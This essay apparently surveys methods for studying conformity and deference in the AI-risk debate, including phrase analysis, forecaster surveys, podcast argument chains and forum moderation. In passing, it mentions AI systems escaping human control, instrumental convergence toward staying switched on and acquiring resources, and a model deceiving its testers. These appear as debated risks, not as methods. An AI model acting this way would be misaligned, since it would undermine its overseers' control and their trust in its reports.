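Optimism about science and general worry are thus two obvious common causes to measure in a survey of the AI camps. If safety researchers and accelerationists answered the same questions about both traits, a researcher could control for them and test whether people's P(doom) still predicted their views on open models.

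## Shared phrasing and shared arguments

Surveys record which answers people choose, but not how they would have made the point themselves. Researchers can study that in the posts, essays and interviews that people in the AI debate have published for years. Similar language may be weak evidence of conformity, even when the members of a camp all sound alike, as critics of each camp often complain. People who work on a subject need technical terms, members of a movement use slogans and labels to show that they belong, and people who hold the same view may defend it with the same argument, whether or not they use the same words.

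### Four terms

"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because those help with almost any goal. The technical term saves writers from repeating most of that explanation each time. Using it shows that someone has come across the literature on AI risk, but critics who want to refute the idea need the term too.

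Santiago Cortés explains "decel" as a word for people who want deceleration or degrowth. An accelerationist could replace it with "people who want slower AI development" and lose only the contempt. Few people seem to call themselves decels, so the word is good evidence of which side its user is on, but it doesn't show whether they formed their opinion of AI before or after they picked up the word.

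"Doomer" can be just as dismissive, but it is a less reliable sign of which side a speaker is on, because people outside the debate have adopted it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), an academic study of arguments about AI, calls the two sides "boomers" and "doomers".

"e/acc" in a profile name is a label rather than part of an argument. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared such labels to naming your college in your biography, according to Santiago Cortés. He thought they also appeal to people in technology because they supply a common enemy. The tag is useful for sorting people into camps, but a researcher who uses it that way must delete it from the texts. Otherwise the researcher will find that accelerationists say "e/acc" more than other people do, simply because the tag was used to identify them.

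These examples suggest testing a term by replacing it with a plain description and seeing what is lost. The result depends on the speaker as well as the term. A student who writes that AI will seize resources "because of instrumental convergence", but can't explain why a system would seek them, has learned what Converse called "what goes with what" and is using the technical term as a badge.

### Guessing someone's side from a phrase

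*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) offers a careful method for measuring how differently two groups talk. It uses speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016 to estimate how well an observer could guess a speaker's party after hearing a single two-word phrase, if the observer initially thought either party equally likely.

The same calculation works for AI camps. Let $q^A_j$ be the share of accelerationists' phrases that are phrase $j$, and $q^S_j$ the share for safety researchers. An observer who hears phrase $j$ should put the chance that the speaker is an accelerationist at

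$$\rho_j=\frac{q^A_j}{q^A_j+q^S_j}$$

The measure is the average probability that the observer gives to the speaker's true side:

$$\pi=\tfrac12\sum_j\left[q^A_j\,\rho_j+q^S_j\,(1-\rho_j)\right]$$

A $\pi$ of 0.5 means that an observer learns nothing about a speaker's group from their phrasing, and 1 means that the observer can always identify the group. Suppose that when accelerationists mention people who want slower development, they say "decel" 30 percent of the time, and safety researchers say it 10 percent of the time. An observer who hears "decel" can be 75 percent sure that the speaker is an accelerationist. But most speakers on both sides use some other word, from which the observer learns little, so $\pi$ is only 0.53. A few striking words can make two groups seem to talk very differently even when most of their phrasing is similar.

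Rare phrases can make this method greatly overstate how much the sides differ. Suppose 1,000 phrases each occur once in the whole collection, spoken by people chosen at random. Every phrase then belongs entirely to one side. A naive calculation treats each as a perfect clue and puts $\pi$ at 1, although the sides don't differ at all. Gentzkow and colleagues showed that this bias can be many orders of magnitude larger than the real difference. Methods that ignored it implied that the parties' language was no more distinct in recent years than in the past. The bias would be worse for AI camps, which have produced much less text than Congress.

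One solution is to assign phrases to camps using every speaker except the one whose camp the observer is guessing. A researcher can also shuffle the camp labels at random and repeat the analysis. If the shuffled camps still appear to speak differently, the method is finding patterns in noise.

After correcting for the bias, Gentzkow and colleagues found that an observer who heard one minute of a speech in 1873–75 could guess the speaker's party correctly 54 percent of the time. The figure had risen only to 57 percent by 1989–90, but it reached 73 percent by 2007–09. Most of the increase came from the parties using different words on the same topic, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" for the same tax, and less came from differences in which topics they discussed.

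Safety researchers write about deception tests and accelerationists write about power stations, so their vocabularies would differ even if they agreed about everything. It is more interesting if they use different words for the same event, for example if one side calls a company's publication of a model "open release" and the other calls it "proliferation". To apply the method, a researcher also has to know which side people are on, and most people who write about AI have no party label. Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the speeches in *Revisiting Group Differences in High‐Dimensional Choices* with an unsupervised language model, which doesn't need such labels to learn from. That approach might suit the AI debate better.

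Even a high score wouldn't show that a camp's members had influenced one another's beliefs. In Congress, some of the shared language came from professionals. Before the 1994 election, the Republicans used focus groups to find phrases that voters liked, and candidates received a memo called "Language: A Key Mechanism of Control". A politician could follow that advice without changing her beliefs.

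Phrasing is also a weak guide to differences of opinion within a side. Across Congress, the correlation between how Republican members sounded and how conservatively they voted was 0.54, but among members of the same party it was 0.13. If AI camps are similar, a researcher could use someone's vocabulary to guess whether they belong to the safety communities, but not whether their P(doom) is 5 or 50 percent.

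### Similarity against a fair baseline

A second approach compares whole texts. A researcher counts the phrases in each text and calculates the overlap between two lists of counts, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

The result is 0 if the texts have no phrases in common and 1 if they use the same phrases in the same proportions. If members of a camp copy each other's language, pairs of texts from that camp should be more alike than other pairs.

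The choice of the other pairs largely determines the answer. Suppose two safety researchers write about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and their posts have a similarity of 0.40. Compared with an accelerationist's post about chip prices, they score 0.10, which makes the researchers look like parrots. Compared with an accelerationist's post about the same attack in the same week, they score 0.34. Most of the apparent echo came from having the same news to discuss, and only the remaining 0.06 needs another explanation. (The numbers are invented.)

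In a master's thesis, Lederrey compared texts on the same topic by matching beers that appeared on two beer-rating websites. The two communities still tended to develop their own vocabularies, so part of a community's language seems to come from the community rather than the topic. But these reviewers had no competing theories to defend, which suggests that a shared vocabulary can develop without any pressure to agree.

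Matching AI texts is harder because someone has to decide what counts as the same topic. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, show how a researcher might start. They used software to find topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI, and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One of the main debates they identified was whether to slow down or speed up AI development.

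Their interviews also suggest an innocent reason for shared phrasing. AI professionals relied on familiar framings partly because they had to keep up with a lot of news and explain their work to colleagues, friends and family. An engineer might call AI "just a tool" at dinner because her parents will understand it, but say something more careful at work. If thousands of engineers do the same, a text analysis will find strong agreement on a phrase that none of them would defend in detail.

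Matching on topic and date can also hide real copying. Opponents quote each other to disagree, so an accelerationist's reply to a safety researcher may contain half of the original post. This raises the similarity between camps and makes the similarity within each camp look smaller by comparison. Researchers should therefore remove quotations before comparing texts. They also have to allow for chatbot use, since people who draft with the same chatbot might sound alike even if they have never read each other.

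### Newcomers

Dates can help to separate people who arrived at a forum already speaking its language from people who learned it there. A researcher can build a statistical model of the forum's language in each month and measure how surprising each newcomer's posts would be under it. For a post of $N$ words, the average surprise is

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P_{\text{month}}(w_i)$$

where $P_{\text{month}}(w_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the word $w_i$ in its context. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 adds 3 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10. If a newcomer's score falls month after month, her language is moving towards the forum's.

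In *No country for old members* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied newcomers in two beer-review communities. According to the survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), members first took up the community's language and later stopped adapting, although it kept changing. The blog post *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker* explains that members typically stopped adapting about a third of the way through their time in the community, whether they stayed one year or ten. After that, they kept the terms of their own "generation" but were less inclined to adopt new ones.

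If AI forums work the same way, a veteran's vocabulary may reflect when he joined more than how independent he is. A member who stays for six years would adopt new terms for about the first two, and could later seem to resist the group's language only because he had stopped updating his own. Researchers might be able to estimate which stage he is in before he leaves, because Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues showed that their method could predict early on how long a member would stay.

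Newcomers can also pick up a forum's vocabulary without adopting its beliefs. On a breast cancer forum that Nguyen and Rosé studied in 2011, long-standing members used more of the forum's jargon and a very informal style, presumably because they had learned how to talk to one another and not because their beliefs about cancer had converged. Someone who joins LessWrong to argue against its members will likewise learn their terms, because they may not understand her otherwise.

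Vocabulary is therefore better evidence of exposure than of conformity. The same caution applies to Field's survey, in which the experts most worried about AI also knew more safety terms. They may have become worried by reading about AI safety, or started reading about it because they were already worried.

Selective departures can also create a false trend toward shared phrasing. If newcomers who dislike a forum's jargon leave after a month, the remaining members will sound more like the forum on average, even though none of them has changed how they write. Researchers should therefore follow the same people over time. They could also compare what those people write on the forum with what they write elsewhere. An engineer who says "instrumental convergence" on LessWrong and "it'll want more computers" on a general technology site has probably just adapted to her readers. If she states a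 P(doom) at the start and end of the study, researchers can check whether her beliefs changed along with her language.

### Arguments on one podcast

People can share an argument without sharing its wording, and vice versa. The best data on shared arguments come from Koçak and colleagues' study of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. The study covers episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that were unavailable.

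Language models did most of the analysis. DeepSeek and Claude each summarised what a guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and GPT-4.1 combined the summaries into one. DeepSeek and Claude then broke each summary into conclusions and their supporting premises, and GPT-4.1 again produced the final version. The models also added premises that the guest seemed to rely on but hadn't stated. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. The models classified 87 of those 209 as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral.

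A "reasoning chain" is the set of premises leading to a conclusion. Yann LeCun, a sceptic of current methods, argued that people can manage catastrophic risks because AI will improve gradually and developers can add safeguards at each stage. He compared this to turbojets, which engineers made safer over decades without first having a general theory of safety. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that no complex software stays free of bugs for ever, and that a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

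Koçak and colleagues paired the optimistic chains with the pessimistic ones and found that 82 percent of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. They then looked for each pair's root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. About 40 percent of these were about what causes what, 26 percent about what will happen, 19 percent about current or past facts, and 11 percent about values. Once the topic was taken into account, the two sides also used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causes and values, so neither can easily claim to be the only one giving reasons.

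The part of the study that bears most on conformity groups each side's chains by causal mechanism, the story of how AI would or wouldn't lead to disaster. The supplement lists 38 mechanisms on the optimistic side and 32 on the pessimistic side. These were the commonest:

| Side | Mechanism | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
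| Pessimistic | Technology in general outpaces human control | 11 | 10 |
| Pessimistic | Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | 10 |
| Pessimistic | AI progress outpaces safety work | 9 | 9 |
| Optimistic | No credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | 10 |
| Optimistic | The danger is human misuse, not AI acting on its own | 8 | 8 |
| Optimistic | AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to people | 6 | 5 |
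| Optimistic | Superintelligence would solve other existential threats | 6 | 5 |

The most common pessimistic mechanism accounts for about 13 percent of the 106 pessimistic conclusions, and the most common optimistic one for about 11 percent of the 87 optimistic conclusions. The supplement's chain counts add up to 115 for pessimistic conclusions and 101 for optimistic ones, so some conclusions must be counted more than once. The shares are 12 and 10 percent of those totals.

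The full lists allow a better comparison than the top entries alone. Two pessimistic entries picked at random would share a mechanism about 5.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for two optimistic ones. The five most common mechanisms cover 44 percent of the pessimistic entries and 35 percent of the optimistic ones. So the pessimistic entries repeated arguments somewhat more often, but both sets were highly varied. Thirteen of the pessimistic mechanisms and 16 of the optimistic ones each came from only one chain.

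The entries could easily have been grouped differently. Three of the four pessimistic mechanisms in the table involve technology advancing faster than people's ability to control it. Merging them would give one mechanism with 30 of the 115 entries, or 26 percent. The optimistic list has fewer large groups to merge, but the eight chains about human misuse could be combined with four in which AI's real danger is making existing social problems worse.

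The models didn't always agree on the groups either. Both DeepSeek and Claude supported 74 percent of the final mechanisms for existential risk. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 reasoning chains without reservation, but they checked the chains against the summaries rather than the original interviews, and they didn't check the grouping. Because the chains come from summaries written by language models, the study can't show whether guests used the same phrases. Summarising may also have made their arguments look more alike, if a model reduced two people's unusual examples to the same point.

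Lex Fridman's choices also affect the results. He chose the guests, and a host who wants interesting conversations has a reason to avoid booking people who make the same argument. He also raised similar themes with different guests, which could have prompted similar answers. His pessimistic guests don't represent the AI safety communities, and the mechanisms they describe include sexual technology replacing men and military robots helping to destroy humanity. The difference between 5.1 and 3.3 percent applies only to guests on one podcast and doesn't measure conformity in either camp as a whole.

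### The same unnecessary details

Even a perfect count of shared arguments would not show how much of the sharing is due to conformity, since people also repeat arguments because they are good. Twelve people who think a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity may each have reached that conclusion independently, since the steps of the argument follow fairly directly from one another.

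Shared details that the argument doesn't need are better evidence of a common source. Many people might think of comparing AI to a technology that became safer through gradual improvement, and they could choose bridges, lifts, vaccines or cars. If six optimists all chose turbojets, they probably got the example from LeCun or from whoever gave it to him. The same goes for pessimists who all choose perpetual motion machines. Similarly, teachers are more likely to suspect copying when two pupils make the same strange mistake than when both give the correct answer.

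A shared example still shows only a common source, and borrowing an apt comparison isn't a fault. A shared error is better evidence of social reinforcement, particularly if someone has publicly corrected it. Suppose a post gives the wrong figure for how often a model deceived its testers, and the author corrects it the next day. If members of one camp are still using the wrong figure a year later, they can't all have checked the evidence. A researcher could collect such errors from both sides and compare how long they last, although errors in widely read posts would spread further regardless of camp.

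### Letters and manifestos

Jointly signed letters are nearly the weakest evidence of shared phrasing, though they look like the strongest. Everyone who signs one endorses the same wording, as with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". Such letters show that people were willing to coordinate in public, but not that their own ways of speaking had converged. The drafters may have chosen the wording because people who disagreed about much else could all accept it.

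A jointly signed letter can distort a similarity score if a researcher counts it once for each signatory. Suppose 20 people have each written an essay, and the average similarity between two essays is 0.20. All 20 then sign a letter that has a similarity of 0.10 with each essay. If the researcher adds 20 copies of the letter to the collection, the average similarity between two texts rises to 0.34, although nobody has changed how they write. The letter should count once or not at all. Texts that the signatories wrote on their own in the months before and after the letter would be more useful.

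A manifesto by one author is better for this purpose, since other people don't have to repeat its wording. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 is the obvious optimist text to trace. Gentzkow and colleagues offer a method in their study of the Contract with America, the platform Republicans campaigned on in 1994. They collected every phrase in it and measured how often members of Congress used those phrases and how well the phrases indicated a speaker's party. Members used the phrases most in 1995–96 and less afterward, but the phrases kept becoming more typical of one party.

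To do the same for Andreessen, a researcher would first remove phrases that were already common among accelerationists. "Technocapital" would be a poor tracer because the e/acc manifesto that Santiago Cortés quotes includes the phrase "technocapital singularity". The researcher would then look for people who began using the remaining phrases only after October 2023. Andreessen's description of preventable deaths as "a form of murder" is distinctive enough to trace, but journalists and critics repeated it too, so a rise in its use wouldn't show which side people were on. Later use mainly by accelerationists who no longer mentioned Andreessen would suggest that the phrase had become part of the camp's own language.

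Submissions to government consultations on AI would be useful for comparing camps, because everyone answers the same questions by the same deadline. Researchers would first have to set aside form letters, in which a campaign supplies the text and supporters add their names. They could then check whether members of a camp who had no common employer or campaign still used the same examples or made the same mistakes.

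## Deference and internal dissent

A borrowed date or probability is harder to notice than a borrowed example about turbojets. If a student says that AGI will probably arrive by 2040, listeners can't tell from her wording whether she worked this out or heard it from a friend. Most people have no time to study AI closely, so much of this borrowing is inevitable. But it can mislead a group when people count a borrowed date as a separate opinion.

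### Copying a better forecaster

Suppose a layperson's guess about when AGI will arrive is typically off by 20 years and an expert's by 10. A layperson who replaces her own guess with the expert's halves her typical error, so deferring seems sensible.

If 100 laypeople made unrelated errors, the average of their guesses would typically miss by only 2 years, because many of the errors would cancel out. If they all copied the expert instead, their individual guesses would improve, but the average would miss by 10 years, five times as much.

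This example makes the laypeople's average look too accurate, because they have probably seen the same films and read the same news. If the errors of any two laypeople have a correlation of 0.3, the average of their own guesses is off by about 11 years, and copying the expert doesn't make it worse. So deference makes a group's average less accurate only if its members started with fairly independent information.

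Counting one expert's opinion several times is a more avoidable harm, because a group that knows all its figures came from that expert can treat them as one opinion. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a post on the EA Forum, argues that people concerned about AI often fail to do this. Its author suspects that everyone treats everyone else's timelines as independent when they all go back to about ten people. People could then become too confident, and those who talk to each other a lot could converge on a date for no good reason. The author suspects that the same happens with P(doom).

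One commenter describes a rule for learning from someone else's probability by multiplying your odds by theirs. The rule works for people who started at even odds and have separate evidence. If Priya and Omar each think a claim is 80 percent likely, their odds are 4 to 1, and their combined evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if Omar got his figure from Priya, she should stay at 80 percent. The commenter proposes a survey to test how closely people follow the rule when they update.

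In 2018, another commenter tried to trace a belief he had heard from more than a dozen people, that AI would soon reach a certain capability. They said they trusted smart people who thought so. He spoke to a couple of those smart people, who said that others were saying it too, and that it came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. A critic could fairly count the dozen opinions as one, but anyone who had dismissed the prediction for that reason would have been wrong.

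### The effective number of opinions

Statisticians have a formula for how much information overlapping opinions contain. Suppose there are $n$ estimates, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

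$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With an average correlation of 0.3, 91 people count as 91/28, or about 3, independent people. Asking more people hardly helps, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$. A thousand people with the same correlation would still count as about 3. Finding people with less similar errors helps much more. At a correlation of 0.1, the 91 would count as 9.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can calculate the real correlation for P(doom), because that requires knowing how wrong each person is, though forecasts that resolve soon could provide a rough figure. The formula also doesn't distinguish copying from shared evidence.

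The number of independent opinions in a community depends on how evenly people spread their deference as well as how many experts they follow. If 91 people divide themselves equally among ten independent experts and copy them exactly, their answers are worth ten opinions. If half follow one expert and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, their answers are worth only 3.6.

### Whom people named in 2022

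The EA Forum post ended by inviting readers to take a survey about deference on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondent's own "inside view" and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had written a long report forecasting transformative AI from "biological anchors". Each was at least twice as common as any of the rest.

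Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky formed a middle group, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. The organisers also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Some of these people rely on similar assumptions or arguments, so the organisers also counted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report as one cluster. Errors by Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano are probably related, so a respondent who named all three may have had fewer independent sources than she thought.

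Respondents who named themselves haven't necessarily reached their views independently either. The original post gives a sample answer from someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030. That person might reasonably claim an inside view, but any flaw in the framework would affect both their answer and Cotra's. The organisers acknowledged that respondents may have differed on what counts as deferring and what counts as thinking for themselves.

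One commenter thought that people often defer without realising it. When someone gives technical reasons for an AI timeline, a listener may think the reasons persuaded her when she mostly trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have given only the reasons that support the conclusion. The post's author replied that deference means giving weight to what someone believes without engaging with their reasons, so accepting a convincing argument isn't deference. The two positions would lead to very different counts of how many people defer. A researcher could test whether individual respondents understood the argument by giving them a strong objection to it, since someone who understood the argument ought to have some idea how to respond.

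Self-selection probably affected the results too. Anyone could take the survey, and people who had thought hard about timelines had more reason to. One commenter on the results suggested that so many people gave "inside view" answers partly "because it's cool to say you have inside views". Someone replied that this could happen even in an anonymous survey, because people don't like admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. These effects would make the respondents look more independent than the forums' other users. But the survey also appeared in a post urging people to be honest about deferring, which may have attracted people who were unusually willing to admit it.

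The survey also couldn't show whom the named people deferred to. If Kokotajlo had taken part of his view from Christiano, respondents who named either man would have been relying partly on Christiano. One reader compared the results with the weights chosen by Epoch, a group that studies AI trends. Epoch relied less on Cotra than the respondents did, and more on the forecasting site Metaculus and the Samotsvety forecasting group.

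Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, and a new one might well produce different names after four years of rapid AI progress. Nobody seems to have asked accelerationists or sceptics of current methods whom they rely on, so the 2022 answers can't show that safety communities defer more than optimist camps do.

A future survey could ask respondents for two estimates, one before taking other people's opinions into account and one after. Some forecasters already distinguish between the two. One EA Forum user, who thinks there is about an even chance of AI automating all AI research within five years, says he usually gives a figure close to his independent view so that people don't defer to each other in a circle. Taking other people's opinions into account makes his range a little wider and his median a little later. If many people do the same, publicly stated timelines will be more independent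 than the ones people act on.

### If your peers changed their minds

The adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters offers a different way to study deference. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would change if various events happened by 2030. For each group, the most informative event was people like themselves changing their minds.

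One question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the probability of human extinction from AI at 5 percent or more by 2030, up from about 0.4 percent. Another was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, would say their probability of catastrophe had halved.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that superforecasters reach 5% | 5% | 30% |
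| Catastrophe estimate if they do | 1% | 28% |
| Catastrophe estimate if they don't | 0.02% | 16.7% |
| Share of maximum information | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Chance that alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% |
| Catastrophe estimate if they do | 0.1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe estimate if they don't | 0.1% | 32.4% |
| Share of maximum information | 0% | 2.43% |

All figures are group medians. The "share of maximum information" compares what a participant expects to learn from the answer to a question with what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. It accounts for both how likely each answer is and how much it would change the participant's mind. Even the best questions scored low, so "highly informative" means only that a question was more informative than the others.

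Rosenberg and colleagues think informational influence is a more likely explanation than normative influence. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something surprising, and you would want to know it too. This explanation fits the sceptics well, because most of them were superforecasters and the question was partly about their own future opinions. A sceptic who imagines that she and her colleagues will put the risk at 5 percent in 2030 is probably imagining the evidence that would persuade them.

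The question gave sceptics little reason to react to alignment researchers, so the table is weak evidence that sceptics ignore them. An alignment researcher who drops from 20 to 10 percent still gives a probability a hundred times higher than a sceptic at 0.1 percent. A better question would have asked what sceptics would think if those researchers' estimates fell below 1 percent. The concerned group did expect to respond to the superforecasters, even though 5 percent was well below most of the group's own estimates.

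Both groups also let people they trusted decide what counted as evidence. The sceptics' second most informative question, about technologies capable of causing extinction, depended on the judgement of a panel of superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 2 percent, and the sceptics' wouldn't change, if a panel chosen by the concerned group decided that most careful people accepted a theoretical solution to alignment.

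To separate the two kinds of influence, a researcher could ask participants what they would think if their peers changed their minds and gave only reasons the participants already knew. Someone who changed her view as much as she would have after hearing new reasons would be responding to something other than new information. She might still be trusting her peers' judgement, so the researcher would also need to check whether she changed her view as much when answering in private.

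### Measuring silence

When a group has few public disagreements, its members may agree, or some of them may be keeping quiet. Comparing anonymous answers with public ones helps to tell these apart, but only if the comparison includes people who say nothing in public. Suppose that 60 members of a forum privately put P(doom) at 20 percent and 40 put it at 2 percent, for an average of 12.8 percent. If half of the less worried members never post and everyone else posts their real estimate, the public average is 15.5 percent. A researcher who compared each person's posts with that person's private answer would find no difference.

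A group may also show *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold a different one. A newcomer who puts AI risk at 5 percent might keep quiet on a forum because she thinks everyone else puts it at 50. If many members do this, each one's silence helps convince the others that they are alone. A survey can detect this by asking people for their own view and for the percentage of members they think share it.

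In the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, gave their own views and predicted their community's views. About 17 percent of respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents had expected 47 percent to agree. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, asked alignment researchers and effective altruists the same two kinds of question and found that each group misjudged some of its community's views.

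A gap of 30 percentage points shows that people misjudged opinion in their field, but not that anyone was afraid to speak. They may have overestimated support for scaling because a few enthusiasts published a lot and attracted attention. Pluralistic ignorance would be a better explanation if doubters were also less willing than enthusiasts to state their view under their own names. Opinions about scaling from 2022 are a poor guide to what researchers think now, and no later survey seems to have made the same comparison for both safety communities and optimist camps.

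People can also lose touch with opinion outside their group. One participant in the 2022 tournament, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, so he wasn't ready to explain to them why he disagreed.

Outsiders make similar mistakes about the forums. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* collected votes from about 30 LessWrong users and compared them with a claim by extreme critics that rationalists want to speed up AI to live forever. Voters most strongly supported an immediate global pause. But they also strongly opposed the option of never building AGI, and almost none wanted one side to pause alone. The poll is weak evidence about LessWrong as a whole because it had so few voters and they chose to take part, but a larger version could include predictions from accelerationists.

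### The cost of disagreeing

Votes are one way to measure the penalty for dissent. LessWrong and the EA Forum let readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. If a comment scores +30 for quality and −20 for agreement, readers rejected its conclusion but still rewarded its author. A researcher could ask outsiders to rate comments for quality without seeing the votes, then check whether comments with unpopular conclusions have lower quality scores than others the outsiders rated equally good. The outsiders would need to include both optimists and pessimists about AI risk, since people tend to rate arguments for their own side more highly.

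Votes don't measure the loss of friends or invitations, and the main evidence for that is people's own accounts. Barnett writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that disagreements about accelerating AI often cause "strong backlash" among effective altruists. He still considers himself one of them, but thinks slowing AI has become a "sacred" value that unites much of the community more strongly than its other values do.

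However, in an EA Forum discussion about "massive social pressure", a commenter who leans towards scepticism about extinction risk reported feeling little of it. The commenter didn't think people had unfairly maligned or censored sceptical views, but did think the arguments for those views had been largely ignored. This doesn't contradict Barnett, because the same person could face a backlash over one post even if most of their posts were ignored.

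It is also unclear who counts as a dissenter. Another user replied that the commenter sounded sceptical but had a probability fairly close to the forum's median, unlike people who thought extinction about as likely as being killed by lightning. The commenter answered that they also disagreed about values, for example in being willing to accept somewhat more risk for faster progress. A survey of P(doom) alone would classify this person as an ordinary member.

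On a forum where most members put P(doom) near 15 percent, someone at 0.001 percent and someone at 95 percent could both feel pressure to moderate their views. A complaint from one side is therefore weak evidence that the group favours the other. Researchers should check whether the group reacts the same way to equally unusual opinions in both directions.

Some exchanges have been friendlier. One EA Forum user told a founder of Mechanize, an AI start-up, that its founders hadn't betrayed the people who funded their earlier work, and that reasonable people would disagree about what to do about AI. In the adversarial collaboration, seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Of the 11 concerned participants, six were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. But the organisers had picked collaborative people and moderated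 their discussions, so a public forum may well be less pleasant.

All this testimony comes from people who were still taking part. Anyone who felt enough pressure to leave would be missing, as would anyone who never had a reason to mention the subject. A survey of former members could help, particularly if it also covered people who left accelerationist groups.

### Who may join

Some optimist communities openly exclude opponents. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a directory of Reddit communities, lists one with 30,911 members. Its description begins "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" and calls it an "epistemic community". The directory omits names, but this one may be r/accelerate, a large pro-AI forum. Another, with 125 members, also excludes the undecided ("No decels or neutrals allowed").

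On such a forum, few people argue for slower development mostly because of the entry rule, so their scarcity is almost no evidence of whether members influence one another. A better test would use questions that the rule leaves open, such as whether companies should release their best models openly or how soon AGI will arrive. Members who argued fiercely about those could still be thinking for themselves about everything except the belief required for entry.

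The number of people a forum bans can also be a misleading measure of its intolerance. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that r/accelerate's moderators had banned more than 100 users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. These users were, if anything, some of AI's most extreme admirers rather than sceptics, so a researcher would need to know the reason for each ban before interpreting the total.

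LessWrong and the EA Forum don't require members to hold a particular view of AI. The EA Forum's guide tells people that they don't need to be experts to post and that an imperfect idea is better than none. It also discourages users from downvoting everything a person writes just because of who wrote it. This rule protects dissenters if people follow it, but moderators can't enforce it unless they notice the votes.

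A forum can discourage disagreement through votes and moderation even if it has no formal test of belief. One LessWrong user complained that moderators had given vague reasons for restricting people and had applied a new rule to a year's worth of old comments. Someone replied that the user was being downvoted even when making sense. The post *The epistemic cost of maximizing signal to noise* discusses whether rules meant to protect good thinking end up suppressing it. Both criticisms were posted on LessWrong itself, and neither shows that the moderators were biased against a particular view of AI.

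Comparing written rules by what they forbid would be fairer. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) classifies the rules of thousands of Reddit communities by topic, with separate categories for divisive content, respect for others and organised mass voting. For AI forums, a researcher could also record whether a rule restricts only one side, as "No decels" does, or both. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) gives an example of a rule that restricts both sides by banning any debate over whether AI art is art.

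People who disagree about AI may also face hostility. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied posts on 21 Reddit communities that support, oppose or argue about AI, and on four general ones. A language model classified 30 percent of posts in the AI-focused communities as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away, compared with 4.4 percent in the general communities. In the pro-AI communities, 67 percent of toxic posts attacked people who opposed AI. Both sides also used Reddit's voting and reporting tools against each other.

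These figures are weak evidence about views on extinction risk. r/accelerate wasn't in the sample, and r/DefendingAIArt supplied about 94 percent of the pro-AI posts that remained after cleaning, so the pro-AI results come almost entirely from one side of a dispute about art. The figures also measure hostility towards opponents, whereas a study of conformity needs to measure how members treat a fellow member who starts to doubt. A researcher might be able to use the study's data for this by following people who had posted happily on one side for months and then said something in favour of the other.

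### Published but ignored

A forum can publish a lot of criticism that its members mostly ignore, as the sceptical EA Forum commenter thought had happened. Counting critical posts would make that forum look open-minded, so researchers should separately measure how often members respond to the argument itself and how often someone changes a claim or plan as a result.

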